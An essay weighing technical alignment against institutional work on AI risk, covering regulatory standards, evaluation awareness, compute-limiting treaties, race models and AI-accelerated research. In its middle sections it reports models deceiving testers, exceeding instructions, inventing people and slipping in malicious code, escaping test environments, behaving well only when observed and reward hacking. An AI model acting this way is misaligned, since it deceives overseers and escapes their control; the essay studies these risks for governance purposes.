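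Most laws are majoritarian plans, which need most people to comply but not everyone. Yudkowsky thought such plans could work for AI if the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself, and if a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Governments might then make researchers publish their safety strategies, or penalise those whose AI did damage, and researchers would copy whatever worked. But this would help only "so long as someone knows how to build a stable Friendly AI". Otherwise researchers would have no success to copy, and governments would be penalising them for failing at something nobody could do.

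Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in intelligence, so he wanted researchers to prepare for a single AI that had to be right on the first try. He argued that this work would still be useful if AI advanced slowly, as a bridge built for trucks can carry cars. So far AI has advanced fairly gradually, which makes legislation more promising than he expected. The technical work has been less useful because of a risk he foresaw, that developers would end up with powerful techniques that nobody could make Friendly without redoing decades of work. One of his examples was neural networks, which the leading developers now use.

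### Can a regulator demand something nobody can do yet?

Governments have sometimes given companies a strong reason to develop a technology by setting a standard before anyone could meet it. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within roughly five years. The companies protested that they didn't have the technology. The government postponed the deadlines and loosened one of the limits, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and exhaust became far cleaner.

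A regulator can therefore sometimes manage without a safety method, at least at first. But engineers already understood the chemistry of catalytic converters, so the law mostly sped up work on a known idea. Inspectors could also run a car on rollers and measure its exhaust. Without that test, companies could have claimed success without having to show it.

Nobody has an equally good instrument for measuring an AI system's goals. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability,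 which makes it hard to match the rigour of those industries. A government could copy the paperwork of nuclear safety fairly quickly, but producing the evidence to put in it would take much longer.

### Technical AI governance

Some researchers work on the tools that regulators lack. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define their field as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. They describe three ways it can help:

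- It can show where governments need to act. For example, someone who follows progress in AI video can predict when fake videos will become a serious problem.
- It can help officials choose between policies, such as making companies register their models or making them disclose information.
- It can make rules enforceable. If auditors could test a model thoroughly without seeing its internal workings, more of them could check whether a company had met a safety requirement.

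Many of these tools do not exist yet. Policymakers in several countries like the idea of watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, but Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods do what policymakers want or will keep working as AI improves. Their list of unsolved problems also includes evaluating models reliably, checking what data a developer used, and confirming where chips are and what they are doing.

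The field would help regulators test AI systems and enforce rules, but it wouldn't give companies a safety method because it excludes work that directly makes systems safer. Social scientists could contribute something to all three, though much more to some than to others.

| What a rule needs | What technical researchers have to supply | What social scientists could supply |
|---|---|---|
| A safety method | A way to build or train AI that reliably pursues the intended goals | Evidence about which methods companies would adopt, and how they respond to deadlines and fines |
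| A test | Measurements that still work when a model suspects a test | Experience of studying people who change their behaviour when someone is watching, and ways to stop companies from choosing lenient testers |
| A compliance check | Tools that show what a company's chips and models are doing | Knowledge of how inspections fail, what protects whistleblowers and when states cheat on agreements |

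Social scientists can help least with the method and most with compliance, because hiding a violation is human behavior.

Reuel and colleagues warn against treating social problems as engineering problems, and say that solving every technical problem on their list would not be enough to solve AI governance. Some tools could also do harm. For example, hardware that reveals a secret training project could help a government spy on ordinary users. Other problems are mainly political, such as giving countries affected by AI a say in international decisions about it.

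### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. People expected it to be much better than its predecessor, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

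The technical part of this decision was the alignment tests, without which OpenAI would have had a better product and no particular reason to hold it back. The institutional part was a release standard and managers willing to apply it the day before a major company event, while some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Outside pressure may also have helped. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a broader push within the industry to slow development until safety measures caught up.

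Holding the model back did not fix its failings, and OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on them. It released one successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Stopping a release also does little about the dangers inside a company, and the models that broke out of their test environments earlier in 2026 were unreleased. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safeguards for the period before release, including sealed environments for research and alignment tests before the company's own staff use a model.

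Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but thought a private company should not be making it. The next company might decide differently, since having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

Another event that day supports him. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out more unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models had. It invented people to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and slipped malicious code into shared software projects. The model stayed on sale despite these alarming results. There was no authority that could act on them,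 and research on institutions could help design one. The authority would still need tests at least as good as the institute's, and those depend on technical work.

### What if a model suspects that it is being tested?

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. American researchers exposed the problem by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

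AI models can also detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to Jackson, the UK institute noted that GPT-6 Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation.

That makes good results much harder to interpret. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 trials. Normally, testers could be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. But if it suspected a test in 960 of the trials, only 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Forty clean trials are compatible with misbehaviour in up to about 7% of such cases. That difference matters a great deal to a company that uses a model millions of times a day.

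A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway. If it has the same suspicion in ordinary use, it might behave well there too, like a driver who slows down for every speed camera because any of them might be working. But OpenAI researchers say that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to a LessWrong post by Ivanov, Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, gave this awareness as one reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

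A model's awareness of being in a simulation also gives people a way to explain away bad results. GPT-6 Astra's attacks might have been harmless play if it thought nothing in the simulation was real. Jackson reports that Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, was still concerned because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked some targets it had described as real.

Psychologists have a similar problem when volunteers guess the purpose of an experiment and try to give the right answers. They sometimes disguise the purpose, or watch people in ordinary life instead. AI developers are trying similar methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring models during training and real use, and audits in which testers try to expose bad behaviour. Each has shortcomings, and OpenAI accepts that it cannot claim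 progress on alignment without being able to measure it.

Social science can help design better studies here, but the Volkswagen case shows the limits of the usual institutional remedies. Volkswagen engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, so investigators could read documents, question staff and prosecute people. Training might produce an AI model that behaves well only when observed, even if nobody at the AI developer intended this or knew about it. A court could then obtain all of the developer's emails and find no evidence of the behavior.

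### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators can do more if they see how a company builds and uses its models. In October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that Anthropic had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described a related arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. The evidence that best shows how a model works may also be the most useful to competitors, so even narrow redactions could leave readers relying on the evaluators' word.

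Institutional arrangements gave METR access, the right to publish and limits on redaction, but its staff still need technical methods to work out what a model can do and how it is likely to behave. Evaluators also have to show that their results mean what they seem to mean. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks them to explain how they checked for reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a shortcut in the test, and for refusals that hide what a model can do.

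Bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Examiners who spend years in one bank can also come to see things as the bank does, so American regulators periodically move them to other banks. AI evaluators could come to share a company's view in the same way, especially if they hope to work there later. Social scientists know a good deal about this problem, and their advice would be useful now, whether or not alignment is solved.

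### Can governments stop something they can't make safe?

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the manufacturer's evidence was too weak, and the law let her keep asking for more. She didn't know the drug caused severe birth defects and had no way to make it safe, but her refusal protected thousands of American children.

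The main reply to Yudkowsky's argument is that institutions can forbid or delay a technology without knowing how to make it safe, as long as they put the burden of proof on its makers. A halt would also give researchers time to look for a method. But a company could not sell the drug in the United States without approval from Kelsey's agency. AI regulators lack that advantage, because someone who trains a dangerous AI system in one country could harm people in every country.

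Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that halting a technology tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy". He argued that if nobody could stop researchers from building one AI after another, somebody would eventually build a disastrous one. The institute he founded has since turned towards policy, and its Technical Governance Team now works on how to make a halt possible.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It aims to postpone, possibly for decades, AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition and persuade or pressure other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries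 paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The agreement would limit the total number of mathematical operations a developer could use to train a model. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent in other high-end chips, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table assumes that each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and is busy half the time.

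| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval or monitoring | Up to about two weeks |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | The coalition must approve and monitor it | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited | More than four years |

Under these limits, nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

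A limit on computing would not last long by itself, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. The limit of 16 chips would therefore have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three, at which point inspectors would have to monitor individual computers. A later post by MIRI's team suggests that for developers who are catching up with existing models, the computing needed may fall to as little as a sixtieth each year, in which case the limit would have to fall below one chip within the first year.

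The draft therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to enforce. Its supporters admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think this ban could be fairly narrow, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also look at the medium-sized training projects that the agreement allows. If a project used an unfamiliar algorithm, somebody would probably have done forbidden research.

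Control over chips might make this more practical than Yudkowsky expected. He thought that whether a single defector could cause a global catastrophe was as far beyond human control as the speed of light. People can't choose how much computing a dangerous AI needs, but if it needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, governments can influence who gets enough. A unanimous plan then becomes closer to a majoritarian one, because a small group that refused to cooperate couldn't do much damage. This would stop being true if someone found a way to build powerful AI on ordinary computers.

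Scher and colleagues admit that under the agreement, people would lose some benefits of AI, America would lose its lead, and inspectors might learn secrets. Governments might also misuse their new powers to monitor researchers and data centres. They answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, if anyone controlled it at all.

The proposal is weakest on politics. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not willing to sign it, but believe they would be if leaders understood the danger. The response to climate change suggests that understanding a danger may not be enough. Work on chips can't answer whether frightened leaders would cooperate or race harder, which is a question for political scientists. MIRI's team seems to recognise this, since an August 2026 post from the team offers a framework for predicting whether a serious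 AI accident would lead to an effective response.

### How much technical work does a halt need?

To stop AI development, governments would need to find the chips and know what people were doing with them, but they would not need a safety method or a test for hidden goals. Finding the chips resembles ordinary police and intelligence work. Officials could follow sales records, look for buildings that use unusual amounts of electricity, and carry out surprise inspections.

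Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors have to tell whether a data centre is running an existing model, which the agreement allows, or training a new one. MIRI's team published several studies of these problems in 2026. One covered limiting the connections between chips, because training a large model requires them to exchange huge amounts of data. Others covered protected areas inside chips that could report on their use without revealing business secrets, ways information could leak out of a monitored data centre, and whether cheats could split a secret training project across many sites.

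The coalition could start before engineers had solved these problems, because inspectors could work inside the data centres. Better tools would let owners use their chips more freely, with fewer inspections. So a halt needs less of a scientific breakthrough than alignment does, and its technical problems are more like those of arms control, where inspectors have decades of experience.

Waiting makes these problems harder, though. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time of writing, but that progress in AI could weaken it. More chips would be in circulation, and states might build secret data centres. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments also have to stop people from running it, which requires much more intrusive controls. This is a good reason to start early on both the institutions and the technical tools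 they would need.

### How would anyone know when to end the halt?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a carefully run development project under global monitoring.

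These conditions still require a safety method and a test. During the halt, researchers could train only fairly small models, and a method that worked on all of them might still fail on a much more capable system, when nobody could undo the damage. Governments could raise the limit in small steps and test the new models each time, but they would need a test that a model could not fool even if it suspected it was being tested.

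Deciding whether experts have reached a consensus is partly a social problem. Companies that wanted to resume work would have a reason to announce success early, while officials whose jobs depended on the halt might never be satisfied. Research on scientific panels could help governments choose members fairly and take dissent seriously. But even a well-run panel could only judge the methods that technical researchers had found.

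MIRI's research agenda on AI governance says that reaching the necessary confidence may take decades, and describes a halt as "not a complete strategy". Governments could avoid the problem by making the halt permanent, but they would have to keep enforcing it however cheap powerful computers became, and would give up whatever good advanced AI might have done.

The United States eventually approved thalidomide in 1998 as a treatment for a painful complication of leprosy. By then, researchers knew that the drug harmed unborn children and how to prevent that harm, so regulators could require pregnancy tests and contraception. Researchers still lack this kind of knowledge about superintelligence.

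## Which work should come first when time is short and developers compete?

A halt would give technical researchers more time, but a foundation that pays to prepare one has less money left for alignment research. People with a fixed budget need to know where the next grant would do the most good and, if they also face a deadline, which projects will be too late unless they start now. The answers can differ, because a very valuable project may be able to wait a few years when a modest one can't.

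### Where would the next grant do more good?

Suppose a good outcome needs both technical success, where researchers find a reliable safety method in time, and social success, where institutions get everyone to use it and share the benefits. If the two are independent, with probabilities t and s, the chance of a good outcome is t × s. With invented values of t = 0.3 and s = 0.6, it is 18%.

Raising t by 0.1 would increase the chance to 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, a gain of 0.06. Raising s by 0.1 would increase it only to 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, a gain of 0.03. The technical improvement helps more because a safety method would be accompanied by good institutions 60% of the time, while good institutions would be accompanied by a safety method only 30% of the time. So effort should go to the weaker factor, unless that factor is much harder to improve. With these numbers, technical work is the better choice as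 long as raising t by 0.1 takes less than twice as much effort as raising s by 0.1.

Difficulty can count both for and against putting a field first, though people often cite it as a reason in favor. If alignment is very hard, t is low, which makes each improvement in t more valuable relative to an improvement in s, but each improvement probably also takes more work. Yudkowsky and Hibbard could have accepted the same arithmetic and still disagreed, because Yudkowsky thought t was tiny, while Hibbard thought the technical problem was manageable and the politics were not.

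The model assumes that work on one factor does not affect the other. If better control over AI also helped a few people seize power, raising t by 0.1 might also lower s. A drop of 0.15 in s would cancel the benefit, because 0.4 × 0.45 is again 18%.

A more serious failure is that the model leaves out halts. If institutions can hold back dangerous AI until somebody finds a safety method, a good outcome no longer depends on finding one by a particular date. Let h be the chance that good institutions manage this when the method isn't ready. The chance of a good outcome is then s × [t + (1 − t) × h], which gives these results for the same t and s:

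| Chance that a halt works (h) | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from adding 0.1 to t | Gain from adding 0.1 to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 28.5% | 0.045 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.03 | 0.065 |

The ranking reverses once h passes about 0.23, so much of the dispute depends on the value of h. People who think a halt is hopeless will reasonably favour technical work more than people who give it a one-in-four chance. But h also depends partly on technical work, since inspectors need technical tools to enforce a halt.

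### Does risk-reducing knowledge include social science?

Differential intellectual progress is an older rule for dividing effort. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2002 that people probably can't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how quickly and in what order technologies arrive. He wanted vaccines and sensors to come before new biological weapons. Muehlhauser and Salamon later extended the rule from technologies to knowledge, because they thought safe AI also depended on solving problems in decision theory and the theory of values.

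The rule is better for screening out projects than for ranking them. A funder who follows it would not pay for research that mainly makes AI more powerful. Technical alignment and research on AI treaties would usually both pass, so the funder would still have to estimate which would do more good for the money. Some projects in each field would fail, such as a safety technique that mostly helps companies build stronger models, or a study of persuasion that mostly helps a government mislead voters.

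Convergence Analysis also distinguishes intellectual progress from other changes that reduce risk. Its example is democracy. A country may lack it even though everyone there knows what it is, and another discovery about democracy might not help much. Similarly, many improvements to institutions probably come from insiders trying to make them run better, without help from researchers. If so, a funder who thinks s is the weaker factor might do better to pay for experienced inspectors than for sociologists.

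### Would it help to slow everything down?

Tomasik took the rule further than most and preferred slower growth in general. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he compared society to a crystal, which has fewer defects if it grows slowly. He accepted that a richer world will probably be more thoughtful, but asked whether a world that took longer to reach a given level of wealth would be more thoughtful at that level.

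Other people who care about the distant future think the overall speed of progress hardly matters, and that what matters is whether solutions arrive before the problems they solve. Faster progress helps people solve problems sooner, but it also brings danger sooner, because people create most of the dangers that could permanently ruin the future. If everything in the 19th century had happened twice as fast, anaesthetics would have arrived earlier, but so would machine guns. Slower progress does leave people exposed for longer to natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, but these disasters are rare enough that the delay adds little risk.

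Tomasik cared about that too, so the disagreement is mainly over whether a general slowdown would change the order, and it might not. A recession would leave less money for safety research and courts as well as for AI, and Tomasik himself relayed the objection that slower growth could cause wars, which could set off an AI arms race. Slowing only AI changes the order much more directly, because it gives treaties and safety research time to catch up. His argument is therefore a better case for slowing the most dangerous AI research than for slowing the economy. It also gets stronger if AI speeds up its own development while legislatures work at their usual pace.

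### How much safety can the leader of a race afford?

Developers who want to be careful still have to worry about their rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much caution a race allows. Each team in their model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone.

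A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Now suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by d and chooses a safety level of x. The follower has two options:

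- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI works with probability x, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so this option is worth x(1 − e).
- **Overtake.** The follower has to make up a gap of d, so it must cut its own safety to just below x − d. Its AI then works with a probability of about x − d, which is also what this option is worth.

Overtaking is better for the follower if x − d > x(1 − e), which simplifies to x > d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e, or complete safety if d/e is above 1, without making overtaking the better choice for the follower. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

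With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can raise safety only to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader can be more careful because its rival has less reason to gamble, even though the leader is no more capable or virtuous than before.

In the original model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. A simple extension is to let it reduce capability by k units. To close a gap of d, the follower then has to cut its safety by d/k, and by the same reasoning the leader's safe maximum is d/(ke). Halving k therefore helps exactly as much as halving enmity. With d = 0.3 and e = 1, setting k to 0.5 gives the leader a safe maximum of 0.6, as lower enmity did. Halving both would give 1.2, so the leader could choose complete safety.

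In this respect diplomats and engineers do the same job, and a funder should support whichever group can halve its number for less money. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, since the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches where cutting corners gains little. But if precautions set a developer back less, the effect is the same as if capability mattered more, so technical safety research can change something Armstrong and colleagues treated as mostly fixed.

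The formula also supports a strong argument for technical work. If nobody has a safety method, developers can't make their AI safer however much capability they sacrifice. This is like making k enormous, and safety then falls to nearly zero at any ordinary level of enmity. But if k is already fairly low and companies still skip precautions, more engineering may help less than an agreement between rivals.

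A larger lead (d) also helps. Doubling it has the same effect as halving enmity (e). Export controls or a single national project could increase the lead, but a government that tries to cripple a rival's AI industry will probably increase the rival's enmity too. If both double, the risk is unchanged. A larger lead also brings one group closer to controlling everyone else.

### More teams and more information

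With more than two teams, the danger depends on how many there are and what they know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that teams' capabilities vary at random between zero and some maximum. The table uses their formulas for an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, so the gap between the most and least capable teams possible is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

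| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in all three rows. But if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Halving enmity would reduce the 67% for five fully informed teams to about 45%.

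Teams that don't know their own position in the race take moderate precautions, but a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer. If this is right, an evaluator who publishes how quickly a company is advancing may make the race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager got more mixed results from a later model. In their model, learning about rivals has two opposite effects, because a developer may find out that it is far ahead and can be careful, or that the race is close. Either effect can be larger. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. The 2013 model is an extreme case, since the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. In a real market,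 several companies can make money from AI at once, which should make them somewhat less desperate to win, at least until one of them thinks it is about to build something that will end the competition.

A funder can't learn the 2026 values of e or k from either model. Social scientists could help estimate them by asking executives and officials how bad they think it would be if a rival succeeded. Engineers could measure how much performance an AI model loses when its developer adds a precaution. Both studies would be fairly cheap, and doing them before spending large sums on either kind of work would be sensible.

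### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Rivals can escape the race if they all agree to be more careful. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down and improving safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in a federal court in California, arguing that an agreement to slow progress was illegal and made their subscriptions less valuable.

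*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, not to a company deciding to slow down by itself. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

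The race model explains why the employees thought this was a problem. A leader with a lead of 0.3 over a rival with enmity of 1 can choose safety of 0.3 without being overtaken. If it slows down alone and raises its safety to 0.5, the rival can win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 70% to about 80%. As the plaintiffs read antitrust law, it would allow a developer to slow down alone, which can backfire, but forbid developers from agreeing to slow down together, which could work.

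Their objection is still serious. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements with each other. Companies that agree to slow down could also use the agreement to keep prices high or smaller rivals out, and the public would find it hard to tell this from slowing down for safety. An independently supervised agreement under a law would deal with this better than promises exchanged on social media.

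Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and wanted the US government to mediate, or at least issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for a waiver before starting. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

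A small amount of institutional work could remove a large obstacle here. A few competition lawyers could probably draft a suitable waiver in weeks, and advances in alignment wouldn't replace that work. But a president who opposes any limit is unlikely to sign the waiver. More research on antitrust law wouldn't change that, though campaigning might. The episode also supports a tentative warning by Convergence Analysis that attempts to slow a risky development may provoke more resistance than attempts to speed up a helpful one.

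### Should specific research wait?

The philosopher Toby Ord considered the best order for different kinds of work in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason to wait was "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like. Somebody might spend ten years on a method for making AI safe and then find that it suits the wrong kind of AI, or that ordinary AI researchers would have found it anyway.

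Ord gave three reasons to do some work early. A movement that is heading in the wrong direction should change course as soon as possible. People and organisations that improve their own abilities early have longer to use them. Early work can also attract money and recruits, so an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. He guessed that research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much in 2014 as later.

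This advice doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. Political influence is one of the general resources Ord wanted people to build early, because they can use it for whatever turns out to matter. But detailed work on institutions suffers from the same nearsightedness as technical research, as Hibbard's 2003 draft regulation showed. Knowledge about how inspectors lose their independence stays useful much longer, because it applies to almost any kind of AI.

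Ord allowed some exceptions, because early research can show whether a danger is real and can give a subject enough academic credibility to attract many more researchers. A commenter added that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. MIRI's early mathematics may have been useful in this way even where it didn't apply to neural networks.

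The advice also depended on having plenty of time. Ord used a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher by 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. He recommended mostly general preparation for a decade, which ended in 2024, and more specific research after that. By his reasoning, specific work on both AI systems and AI institutions should now get a much larger share of the effort, because people can see what kind of AI they are dealing with.

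### Work that has to happen in sequence

Ord's remaining reason to start early was serial depth. Some projects have stages that must be done in order, just as builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. On such a project, ten times as many researchers may finish hardly any sooner. If alignment needs a long series of discoveries that each depend on the last, researchers have to begin long before the deadline. This is one of the best arguments for putting technical work first. But Ord was less certain of it than of his other points, and the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

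Institutional work also has steps that must happen in order. A country can't inspect data centres before it has hired inspectors, and it usually can't hire them before a legislature has passed a law. Which kind of work should start first depends on how long each sequence takes. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs six one-year stages, a treaty needs four, and superintelligence is seven years away. Technical work would then have to start within a year, while work on the treaty could wait up to three.

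AI can change both the deadline and the length of each stage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of how much it has. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

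The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. But even the lower figures would matter to anyone with a long project.

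In the illustration, if the pace doubled, superintelligence would arrive in three and a half years instead of seven, too soon for a treaty that takes four. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would arrive in five years, and the treaty would be finished with a year to spare. If AI also made the technical stages five times faster but did not speed up the treaty, the technical work would take about 14 months, and the treaty would become the project that has to start first.

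Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who didn't work on the assessment, gives a reason to think AI could shorten technical work this much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she reasons as follows:

1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing used to train it and on how good the algorithms are. If overall progress has doubled but computing is growing no faster, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
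2. Researchers need computing for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two are about equally important, labour has to increase by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Her rough guess for the current increase is therefore ten times.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's employees informally reported a figure of about 12. She compares the effect to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. This would make a long chain of reasoning go ten times faster, which giving each researcher nine assistants would not. If she is right, AI weakens the argument from serial depth for technical research but barely affects it for work that has to wait for an election or for another government to reply.

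Applying this to alignment has two problems. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, but nobody can reliably measure whether a model's goals are safe. AI might therefore speed up work on stronger models much more than work on alignment. In the illustration, if alignment still took six years when superintelligence was three and a half years away, the technical work would be even later than the treaty. Researchers also have to trust the AI that helps them. A model with hidden goals could do excellent work on benchmarks but subtly bad work on the method meant to expose those goals.

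Companies may also be slow to notice how fast they are moving. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A government that waits for such an announcement before starting to hire inspectors will have lost several months.

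Some readers drew much more alarming conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away, although the estimates could be wrong and people could still stop the companies. If only a year remained, a new treaty and a new theory of alignment would probably both come too late. People would have to rely on existing institutions and techniques, such as company release standards, emergency powers and monitoring of deployed models.

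### Which problems can people leave to later AI?

If AI is about to make research much faster, one might do only the work needed to get a trustworthy AI and leave the rest to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a strong version of this argument. On this view, if the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, it will take over and nothing else will matter. If it has the right goals, people can ask it to solve their other problems, so they should work only on alignment now. If correct, this would be a powerful argument against putting social science first, since an honest superintelligence could do research on institutions well.

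MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon find drugs much faster than people do, there is little point in hiring more chemists to search by hand. But they think this argument for waiting fails for several important problems.

Some problems will arise before there is an AI that could solve them. For example, a group could use moderately advanced AI to take control of a country, and a later superintelligence would then belong to that group. This danger will probably come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because an AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

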